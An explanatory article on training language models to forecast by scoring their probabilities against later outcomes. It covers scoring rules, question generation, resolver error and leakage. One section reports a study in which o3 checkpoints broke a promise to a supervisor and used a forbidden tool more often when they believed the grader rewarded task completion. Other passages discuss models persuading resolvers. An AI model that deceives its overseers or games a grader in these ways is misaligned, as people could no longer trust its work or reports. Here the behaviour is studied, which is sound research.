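# Rewarding AI forecasts and advice by what later happens

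## How a later event can serve as a reward

Outcome-based training teaches a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to forecast. A trainer asks the model how likely a future event is. The model reads the evidence it is allowed to use, reasons in writing and gives a probability. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the probability against it, and the training program adjusts the model to make forecasts like the better-scoring ones more common. Researchers have trained models this way since 2025, mostly on questions about politics, economics, business and sport.

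The underlying technique is reinforcement learning. Ordinary training pushes a model to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes an attempt, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and the model's internal settings are adjusted to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers call one complete attempt, from reading the question to stating a probability, a rollout. In principle, rewards can come from any source, and the choice of source largely determines what the model learns.

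### One question from start to finish

On 15 January 2026 the United States charged a 50% tariff on imports from India. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) explains its training set-up using the question of whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or termination of that tariff before 1 March. The question is a good example because its answer was far from obvious.

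The forecast date is 15 January, so the model may read only news published on or before that day. The available reports were gloomy. Dawn's *India-US trade deal stalled after Modi did not call Trump* (2026), from 9 January, quoted the US commerce secretary blaming the delay on a phone call that India's prime minister never made. It also mentioned a new warning from Trump that tariffs could rise further unless India bought less Russian oil. But the two governments were still talking. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio, India’s Foreign Minister Hold Call as Trade Talks Drag On* (2026), from 14 January, reported that the US secretary of state had just discussed trade with India's foreign minister.

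A forecaster with no news could still answer with the base rate, the share of similar questions that resolve yes. It was 27% in the training set of Turtel and colleagues. Base rates are more useful than they look. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, uses a scale on which answering 50% to every question earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Answering 18.8% to every question, the share of equivalent questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, earned 22.3. The model that Mantic went on to train scored 38.6 before training.

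The trainers now take eight rollouts on the tariff question. The model and the news are the same each time, but the model generates text partly by chance, so the reasoning and the final number vary. Suppose, for illustration, that the rollouts end in 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

On 2 February, 18 days after the forecast date, Trump announced on social media that he had made a deal with India. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts India Tariffs in Deal He Links to Russian Oil* (2026) reported that one 25% levy would fall to 18% and that a second, punitive 25% duty would end. An executive order on 6 February, the White House's *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026), formally ended the punitive duty for goods entering the United States from the next day.

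A resolver, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns these events into a yes or a no. It applies the resolution criteria, the written rule for what counts, by when and according to which source. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Lowers IEEPA Based Tariffs on India* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the overall rate as falling from 50% to 25% at once, with a further cut to 18% to follow. The answer is slightly open to argument, because half of the tariff remained after the order, but the natural reading is yes, since the 50% tariff no longer existed. If the question had asked whether the United States would end its tariffs on India, the answer would have been no.

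The horizon is the time between the forecast date and resolution. It was 22 days, counting to the executive order. Without a deal, the resolver would have had to wait until the deadline, 45 days after the forecast date, because a "no" on a question like this becomes certain only when the deadline passes.

A common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1. The rollout that ended in 40% has an error of 0.36, the one that ended in 5% has an error of 0.90, and the average over all eight is 0.69. Three rollouts (20%, 30% and 40%) had errors below that average. The training program makes the text of those three, including the reasoning, somewhat more probable in future and the text of the other five somewhat less probable.

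This alone does not show that 5% was a bad forecast. If talks in that state produce a deal one time in ten, then 10% was the best possible forecast, and the update pushed the model away from it. Trainers rely on a large number of questions to average out such errors. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076. Across that many questions, trainers hope to see, among other things, calibration, which means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that answered every question with the base rate would be well calibrated, yet its forecast about India would reflect nothing specific to India.

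### Waiting for the answer, or hiding it

The story above is slightly inaccurate in having the trainer wait for the news. Turtel and colleagues trained on events that had already resolved and hid the later news from the model, which researchers call a backtest. This works because a language model's training text is supposed to contain nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, so the model should not know how later events turned out. Mantic's roughly 10,000 questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, all after the cutoff of the model being trained.

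The formal definition makes it clear why this is legitimate. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, write a forecast of a yes-or-no event as an estimate of

P(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ

where Z is the outcome (1 for yes), t is the moment of the forecast, I_t is the information available before that moment, and τ is the date on which the question resolves. The formula restricts what the forecaster knows. It puts no restriction on what the trainer knows.

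People cannot practise forecasting on past events whose outcomes they already know. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* that nobody can sincerely estimate how likely the collapse of the Soviet Union looked in 1980, because everybody knows that it collapsed. A model can at least try if its training data ends early enough and it has newspaper articles labelled by date.

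The alternative is live forecasting, where the questions concern events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that generates an average of about 2,047 such questions a day, collects the model's forecasts, and updates the model as the outcomes come in. Most trainers still prefer backtests, which can cover a year of news in one training run. *OpenForecaster*, a write-up of one backtesting project, attributes this preference to the weeks it takes to get a useful signal from real future events. In a backtest, however, the answer already exists, often in thousands of articles, and must be kept from the model. Any route by which the answer reaches the model is called leakage. Live forecasting largely avoids leakage because no answer has been recorded yet.

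### What an event has over a human rater

For most open-ended tasks, developers base rewards on approval. People choose which of two answers they prefer, or a second model trained on such choices does so. Suppose a rater compares two rollouts on the tariff question on 15 January, one ending in 10% and the other in 40%. The rater can judge them only by how they look, such as how thorough and fluent they are and how close they come to the rater's own hunch. A model trained on those judgements will get better at producing forecasts that look right, but these can be wrong without anyone noticing at the time.

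Recent evidence suggests that training can move a model towards its grader's preferences in this way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a coding job in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the job.

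The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had absorbed the belief that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had absorbed the belief that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So as training went on, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

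The experiment used an automated scorer as the grader, so it did not directly test human approval, and none of its tasks involved forecasting. But Højmark and colleagues describe a general worry that still applies, which is that a model aiming for a flawed grader's approval will choose what looks correct over what is correct.

An event gives a model much less to exploit. The order of 6 February did not depend on how persuasive any forecast was. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the resolver is a separate language model that records the outcome using later news and never sees the forecast. It can get an outcome wrong, but the wording of a forecast cannot bias the error in the forecast's favour. The paper contrasts this with using a language model to judge answers. Such a judge re-reads the information the forecaster already had and may share its blind spots, whereas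 the resolver has new information about what happened.

This advantage is real but sometimes overstated. The model learns to predict what the resolver will record, which may differ from what happened. If the resolver tends to answer "no" when coverage is thin, the model can learn that tendency too. An accurate reward also does not guarantee an honest model. Højmark and colleagues note that even under a perfect grader, a model that aims for a high grade could behave badly where nobody is grading.

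### The comparison with mathematics and code

Developers already use rewards that a model cannot earn by flattery. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has produced much of the recent progress in machine reasoning. Forecasting looks like a natural extension, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one.

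They also name two difficulties, delay and noise. A test suite gives a result in moments, and the trainer can rerun it as often as needed, whereas the tariff question took three weeks to resolve and will never run again. Noise is arguably the harder problem. Code that passes a thorough test suite probably works, but a 90% forecast that comes true may have been sound or reckless, and a single outcome can't show which. *OpenForecaster* warns that on yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning reaches the right answer often enough for training to reinforce it.

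Forecasting covers a wider range of subjects than exact checking, which works only for mathematics, code and similar closed problems. Elections, court rulings and trade deals all have outcomes that eventually become known. Zou and colleagues argued in 2022 that forecasting questions are hard at first but easy to grade afterwards, which no one can promise for open problems in philosophy.

### How the method developed

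Scores from the early work are no guide to what current models can do, but its design still shows in later work. Zou and colleagues built Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, together with more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by publication date. The sorting was important because it let them limit a model to what a forecaster could have read at the time. Their best model got 65% of the true-or-false questions right, compared with 92% for the aggregated human forecasts and 50% for guessing.

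Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used outcomes to select good reasoning. They generated 73,632 written forecasts on resolved questions and kept those that scored better than the human crowd. The boldest forecasts that turn out right beat the crowd by the widest margin, so a model trained on them can become overconfident. The researchers therefore also discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, which left 13,253. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further) on a sample of these. Their full system had an average squared error of 0.179, compared with 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.149 for the crowd.

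That model learned nothing from the roughly 60,000 rejected forecasts. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used direct reinforcement, which lets a model learn from failures too, because every rollout on a question moves the model towards or away from what it wrote. They trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, once each and in date order. A second pass led to severe overfitting because the model had in effect learned the answers.

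Newer systems apply the same reward to more of the forecaster's work. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search for its own evidence during training, so the outcome also shapes how it searches. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this too, and has the model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves, so one outcome provides a reward for several forecasts.

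### Forecasts and advice

In all of this work the model's answer is a probability, but people more often want advice, where the answer is an action. An Indian textile exporter in mid-January 2026 had little use for "20%" by itself and needed to know whether to ship now and pay the 50% tariff or hold the goods until March.

The event that scores the forecast is harder to use for scoring the advice. Goods that entered the United States from 7 February escaped the punitive duty, which favors "wait", but the buyer might have gone elsewhere in the meantime, and waiting might have been a poor bet that happened to succeed. Grading the advice properly would require the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened if the exporter had shipped at once, which nobody can observe. Forecasts avoid this difficulty as long as they don't affect the event. One executive order is enough to grade eight rollouts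 that give eight different probabilities, whereas an exporter with one shipment can follow only one piece of advice.

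## Writing questions and recording their answers

Training takes thousands of questions like the one about India's tariff. Each one requires finding an event, writing and checking the question, and recording what happened. Researchers now use language models for most of this work.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025), the full paper on the OpenForecaster project, gives an example based on a Guardian live blog of 17 July 2025. A language model picked an event from the blog and wrote a question about it as if nobody yet knew the answer: who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025? It added a line of background about the coming vote in parliament and wrote resolution criteria, under which only an official announcement from the parliament counts and the answer must be a full name. It then copied the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko,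 from the blog.

For each draft of this kind, a second model checks whether the article supports the answer, whether the question is about the future, and whether the answer was definite by the time the article appeared. The program discards any draft that fails a check.

In this example the answer came before the question. When the question comes first, a resolver has to search later sources for the answer. Sometimes nobody can answer the question as written, perhaps because the source named in the criteria has stopped publishing. The resolver should then annul the question, which means cancelling it so that no forecast on it earns a reward.

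### Why the criteria matter

In January 2026 US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, from his compound in Caracas. Users of the betting site Polymarket had bet millions of dollars on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and many of them thought the raid counted. Quartz reported that the raid killed 75 people but that Polymarket ruled that it was not an invasion. The contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". According to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela*, the company said it would pay out only if the US military took control of Venezuelan territory.

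Someone who had foreseen the raid in detail could still have lost money on this contract. A model trained on the question would likewise be rewarded for predicting how Polymarket would apply the sentence about control. This is reasonable if the prompt includes that sentence. If the training set kept only the headline question, the model would be penalized for a sensible reading of "invade".

### Three sources of questions

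Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, where people bet on events, supplied most of the early training questions. Their users write the questions, and the users' own forecasts provide a standard of comparison. But the supply is limited and the topics follow the users' interests. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, reproduce a count by topic of the questions in ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. For the three largest forecasting sites in it, the counts give these shares:

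| Topic | Polymarket (914 questions) | Metaculus (722) | Manifold (372) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| Politics and governance | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| Economics and business | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Science and technology | 2% | 24% | 18% |
| Security and defense | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Other | 0% | 17% | 41% |

Many questions on Manifold are personal, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym that day. Researchers often try to remove these by dropping questions that attracted few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that this also removes many good questions, especially ones that resolve quickly.

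Statistical databases can supply questions in bulk, but the questions cover an even narrower range. Half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench come from a single database of armed conflict, and all of those follow one of two templates that ask whether some type of event will become more common in some country.

A second approach is to give a language model the news up to the forecast date and ask it to write questions about what happens next. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues produced 5,620 yes-or-no questions this way. They used old news, so a resolver could look up the answers immediately. The model writing the questions saw no later articles, which kept it from favoring events that did happen, unless it remembered them from training.

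Questions written in advance have a different skew. The news is full of plans and deadlines, so a model told to write questions will often write ones about whether a plan will be carried out on time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that questions about whether a large institution would follow through on an announced intention within three months almost always resolved no. A model can do well on such questions just by learning that large institutions are slow.

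The third approach is to work backwards from a later article, as in the Ukrainian example. This takes little work and the article supplies the answer to each question, but newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from news reports. One is whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, and anyone asked should have said it was extremely unlikely, but the recorded answer is yes. A model trained on many questions like this would learn that oddly specific events tend to happen.

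Working backwards from news articles also leaves out some reasonable questions. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have wanted to predict a company's revenue for late 2025. But if the company closes early that year, journalists write little about its later revenue, so few questions about it enter the training set.

Chandak and colleagues avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking for a name or a place instead, but a weaker version of the problem remains. The question about Ukraine presupposes that the country will have a new prime minister by 17 July, which a forecaster reading month-old news might not have expected.

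### From 745,000 drafts to 52,183 questions

The training set that Chandak and colleagues built, called OpenForesight, shows how much of a model's output is unusable. They began with 248,321 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. The choice was partly forced on them, since Reuters, the Associated Press and many other outlets block automated collection. A model wrote three draft questions for each article, and the filters then reduced the total as follows:

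| Stage | Questions left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 744,963 | |
| Validity check | 295,274 | Mostly drafts whose answer the article did not clearly establish |
| One question per article | 157,260 | Weaker questions from the same article |
| Removing giveaways | 150,500 | Questions that still contained their own answer after rewriting |
| Answer type | 62,279 | Questions with numerical answers |
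| Date | 52,183 | Events that resolved before 2024 |

The validity check removed 60% of the drafts, and the filter on answer type removed 59% of the questions left at that point. As a result, OpenForesight trains a model to answer questions about who, where or which, but not questions with numerical answers, such as inflation rates, vote shares or death tolls.

Filtering the questions made training more effective. Chandak and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. The model became worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because so many of them gave away their answers. It improved with 30,000 questions filtered only to remove giveaways, and improved further with 10,000 fully filtered questions, in a third as many training steps.

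To check the final set, they gave another model each question with its source article. The model answered 95% correctly. This is good evidence that the answers match the articles, but the check would not reveal a mistake in an article.

It also would not reveal a wrong date. Newspapers sometimes report an event weeks after it happened, and a question written from such a report treats a past event as a future one. Chandak and colleagues dated each training question by the earlier of the article's publication date and the resolution date proposed by the model that wrote the question. For the test set, they had a model with a search tool look for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and kept only the 64% of questions that had resolved within the test period. They did not run this search on the training set because of the cost, so that set probably contains a fair number of questions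 written from late reports.

Other researchers have since reused the recipe on newer articles. Ye and colleagues generated a set of the same size, with events from August 2025 to February 2026, to compare their method fairly with OpenForecaster. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests models by replaying past news to them, applied much stricter filters. It began with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and kept 330 questions, or about 3 for every 100 articles, compared with 21 for every 100 in OpenForesight. A test needs fewer questions than a training run, and each bad question distorts the result more.

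### How often the recorded answer is wrong

Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, wrote their questions before anyone knew the answers. The questions were meant for testing models, but someone training a model could use the same system. It started with 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies. A model that could search the web drafted one to seven rough questions from each. Without web search, models tended to propose questions that were already settled, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its operators had already moved it to 2026.

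Another model turned the rough questions into 14,073 precise ones. Other models then graded each question on its quality, its clarity and whether a model could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three passed, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

The researchers wrote the questions around the start of October 2025 and resolved them in mid-January 2026. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. 436 questions (29.1%) resolved yes, 1,058 resolved no and 5 were annulled, all by Opus. The Gemini copies tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

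An expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. Three of them should have been annulled, one because a US government shutdown had interrupted the data and two because the source named in the criteria did not publish the required figures. The automatic resolver had annulled only one of the three. It had also recorded one "yes" that should have been "no" and one "no" that should have been "yes", for a total of four errors.

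The published rates are a little higher than these counts. Bosse and colleagues assume that, before the check, every possible error rate was equally likely. If the expert finds k cases in 100, the average estimate is then

(k + 1) / 102

which gives 3.9% for questions that need annulling and 4.9% for wrong resolutions. With so small a sample the uncertainty is large. The 95% intervals run from 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments and from 1.6% to 9.8% for wrong resolutions.

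Bosse and colleagues report a lower annulment rate for their automatically generated questions than the roughly 8% at Metaculus, where people write the questions. But 8% lies inside the uncertainty interval around their own rate, so the comparison does not establish that the automatic questions are better. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions found a higher rate of problems, rejecting 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. It seems safer to conclude that the two kinds of question are about equally sound.

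Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 325 hours to check all 1,499 questions and more than 11,000 hours to check OpenForesight, so trainers have to accept some wrong answers.

Resolvers do well on prominent events because the facts appear in many places, and a lack of reports is good evidence that the event didn't happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, news outlets would have reported it widely. Resolvers do badly on obscure events that didn't happen. For example, one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list under particular executive orders. To answer it, a resolver has to work through a database that ordinary searches don't reach. The Gemini copies found nothing in their search results and got the answer wrong.

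### Keeping the resolver away from the forecast

Suppose the resolver for the sanctions question could read the model's forecasts. One rollout might argue convincingly that the Treasury must have added the names by now. A resolver with little other evidence might accept the argument and record a yes. The rollout would then earn a high reward for being persuasive, and training would produce more arguments like it.

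This cannot happen in the set-up of Turtel and colleagues, because the resolver never receives a forecast. The resolver, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that is not updated during training, records all the answers before training begins. When it makes a mistake, every rollout on that question is scored against the same wrong answer, so the mistake adds noise to the forecaster's training signal.

The model can still learn the resolver's systematic errors, such as missing additions to sanctions lists. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver can't answer with high confidence. This should remove many of these cases, but the remaining questions are more often about well-reported events.

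The separation is also harder to maintain when answers are names, because a program has to read the forecaster's answer to decide whether, for example, "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person. Chandak and colleagues use a small language model for this during training. It agreed with a larger model about 97% of the time, and manual checks found both to be right in at least 95% of cases. A forecaster could learn to phrase answers so loosely that the matching model accepts them too often, though short answers leave little room for this.

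### What wrong answers do to the best forecast

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating its true belief. This guarantee applies to the answer that the resolver records, so recording errors change which forecast has the best expected score.

Let p be the true probability of an event and η the chance that the resolver flips the answer, turning a yes into a no or the reverse. There are two ways for the record to show a yes. Either the event happens and the resolver gets it right, or it doesn't happen and the resolver gets it wrong. The probability of a recorded yes is therefore

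(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

With η at 5% and p at 0.99, this comes to 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.941. If an event is 99% likely, a model will score best, on average, by forecasting 94.1%. The best forecast is 95% for a certain event and 5% for an impossible one, while forecasts near 50% hardly change.

How much this worsens an honest forecaster's expected score depends on the scoring rule. Under the squared error used for the tariff question, saying 0.99 instead of 0.941 worsens it by only 0.0024. Under the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded answer, it worsens by 0.057, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

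Paleka and colleagues calculated how much a forecaster could gain by avoiding very confident forecasts. They used the log score and assumed that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best such policy is to report the true probability but never go below 2η / (1 + 2η) or above 1 / (1 + 2η), where η is the share of answers flipped. With 5% of answers flipped, the limits are about 9% and 91%. The gain is less than 1% of the average penalty, because most questions in such a set have true probabilities far from 0 and 1. It would be larger in a set with many near-certain questions.

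A careful pipeline probably flips fewer than 5% of answers. Of the four errors found in the check by Bosse and colleagues, two were flipped answers and two were missed annulments. If 2% of answers are flipped, the best forecast to report for an event with a 99% chance of happening is 97%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for an earlier set of generated questions.

Real errors are also unlikely to be symmetrical. A resolver might miss 5% of the events that happened, because hardly anyone reported them, but never record one that didn't happen. If an event has probability p, the probability of a recorded yes is then 0.95p. The best report for a 99% event is still about 94%, but for a 1% event it is 0.95%. Training on these answers would therefore lead a model to underestimate nearly certain events but barely change its forecasts of unlikely ones.

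## Scoring a probability once the answer is known

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward, so a badly chosen scoring formula can teach it to state probabilities that its evidence doesn't support.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could gain by "playing the system", working out what would score well instead of what the weather would do. He proposed the squared error used in the tariff example, now called the Brier score, because it gives forecasters no reason to do this.

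### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose that an event has a true probability q and the forecaster reports p. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Lower is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only honestly reporting q minimizes the average penalty. If q is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

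The standard reference on such formulas is Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Write S(p, 1) for the reward when the event happens and S(p, 0) for the reward when it doesn't. The rule S is proper if, for every p and q,

q S(q, 1) + (1 − q) S(q, 0) ≥ q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

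Plain accuracy, which counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. The table shows the average score for different reported probabilities when the true probability is 70%.

| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.63 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 70% |
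| 99% | 0.29 | −1.39 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 70% |

Scoring by accuracy neither penalizes nor rewards an honest report, so a model trained on accuracy alone gets the same reward for reporting 70% as for reporting 100%.

Rewarding a model with the probability it gave to the actual outcome encourages it to exaggerate. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an honest report scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 100% scores 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score, despite its intuitive appeal, also fails to encourage honest forecasts of continuous quantities.

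Many formulas are strictly proper, and Leonard Savage gave a general recipe for them in his 1971 paper *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*. The recipe starts with any curve G(p) that bends upwards everywhere, and uses the straight line that touches the curve at the reported p. The line's height at 1 is the reward for a yes, and its height at 0 is the reward for a no. If a forecaster's true probability is q, their expected reward is the line's height at q. The line lies below the curve except where the two touch, so this height is greatest when the forecaster reports q. The curve −p(1 − p) produces the Brier score.

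Under a proper scoring rule, honest probabilities give a forecaster the best expected score, but the incentive changes if only first place counts. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. If it answers them all as though one party were certain to win the coming election, it will score very well about half the time and very badly otherwise. This gives it a better chance of topping a leaderboard than honest probabilities would. A developer who tests many models and keeps the top scorer may therefore select one that took a large risk and got lucky.

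### The log score and its unlimited penalty

The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it has no lower limit. If the event happens, the log score is −2.3 after a forecast of 10%, −4.6 after 1%, −6.9 after 0.1%, and minus infinity after 0%. The Brier scores for the same four forecasts are 0.81, 0.98, 0.998 and 1.

A training program can't use an infinite penalty, so trainers clip the probabilities, replacing extreme values with a fixed limit before scoring. Turtel and colleagues used limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes −6.9 the worst possible log score. An answer without a readable probability got −8, so the model could not gain by failing to answer. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores the confidence of AI agents as they work through tasks, sets the limit at one in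 a million, making the worst score about −13.8.

Clipping weakens the guarantee at the extremes. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, all reports below 0.1% get the same score. Ye and colleagues analyze a slightly different version, which applies a 0.1% floor only to the probability given to the actual outcome, and show that a false report can score better on average than an honest one. Suppose an event has a 0.05% chance. If it happens, a report of 0% and an honest report both score −6.9. If it doesn't, the 0% report gets a perfect score and the honest one gets slightly less. The average gain from lying is only about 0.0005, so this is a small flaw unless a training set is full of nearly impossible events.

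Trainers often prefer the Brier score because it needs no clipping. Mantic reports in a guest post for Thinking Machines that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because a bounded reward varies less from one rollout to the next. Thinking Machines' public training recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, also uses a Brier reward.

### Spherical and beta scores

The spherical score corrects the linear score by dividing the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), the length of an arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p). The expected score is then highest when that arrow points in the same direction as the arrow to (q, 1 − q), which happens only when p = q.

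Beta scores let the trainer choose which probabilities matter most. Suppose protecting a crop from frost costs a farmer a tenth of what the frost would destroy. Protection pays whenever the chance of frost is above 10%, so a wrong forecast harms the farmer only if it falls on the wrong side of that threshold. Someone else's threshold might be 60%. Schervish proved, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that proper scores for yes-or-no events amount to a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds.

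The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A beta score uses a weight proportional to

t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1)

where the trainer picks α and β. The weight of Beta(2,8) peaks at 12.5%, so this rule emphasizes the difference between unlikely and very unlikely events. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%. Beta(1,1) is the Brier score again, apart from a constant factor.

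### Measuring calibration

Trainers also report calibration separately, usually as expected calibration error. The program sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten, by stated probability. In each bin it compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened, and then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share that happened in bin b − average forecast in bin b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. Lower is better. Brier published an early comparison of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

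A forecaster who always answers the base rate is well calibrated, as with the tariff question, and a more useful forecaster can look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and ask, for each one, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, since one of the hundred events happens. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The events given 10% happen 20% of the time, and the events given 0.5% never happen. The expected calibration error is 0 for the first forecaster and about 0.01 for the second, even though only the second separates likely candidates from unlikely ones.

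Proper scores rank these two forecasters correctly. The average Brier score is 0.0099 for the first and 0.0085 for the second, and the second also has the better log score. The calibration penalty arises partly because there is only one conclave. If the front-runners as a group have a 50% chance, the share of winners in their bin will be 20% after half of all conclaves and 0% after the rest, so the bin will look miscalibrated after any single conclave.

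A weakness of Brier scores is that they depend heavily on the questions. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b gets an average score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.0475 if one in twenty does. A score of 0.10 would be much better than this baseline on the first set and much worse on the second, so only scores on the same questions are comparable. Because the baseline is already low for rare events, skill in forecasting them hardly changes the average.

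### When the model has to name the answer

The question about Ukraine's next prime minister has no fixed list of answers. The model names one person and states its confidence, c, that the name is right. Chandak and colleagues score this pair as follows:

- 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right
- −c² if the answer is wrong

They start from the Brier score for events with several possible outcomes, and assume that the model gives zero probability to every answer it didn't name. This is usually false, as they acknowledge, but it removes the need to list every possible answer. An answer given with zero confidence always scores 0, while one given with complete confidence scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

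Let r be the true chance that the named answer is right. The expected score works out to

r² − (c − r)²

The best confidence for any given answer is therefore r, which gives a score of r². This score is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the formula rewards both choosing that answer and reporting confidence honestly.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. Without the point for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

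They also prove that the log score cannot safely replace the Brier score here. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and −0.69 from the log score, a total of −0.19. A nonsense answer with zero confidence earns 0, and it scores higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more points for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the log score is unbounded.

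Damani and colleagues tested their reward on trivia and mathematics rather than forecasting. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a model rewarded only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The same model trained with their reward had a calibration error of 0.03 and almost the same accuracy, 62.1%.

This reward works less well for forecasting because even the best guess is often unlikely to be right. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on 207 validation questions written from Guardian articles. The model rewarded only for accuracy had a negative average score, worse than if it had stated zero confidence every time. The accuracy reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the model isn't penalized for confidence that is far too high.

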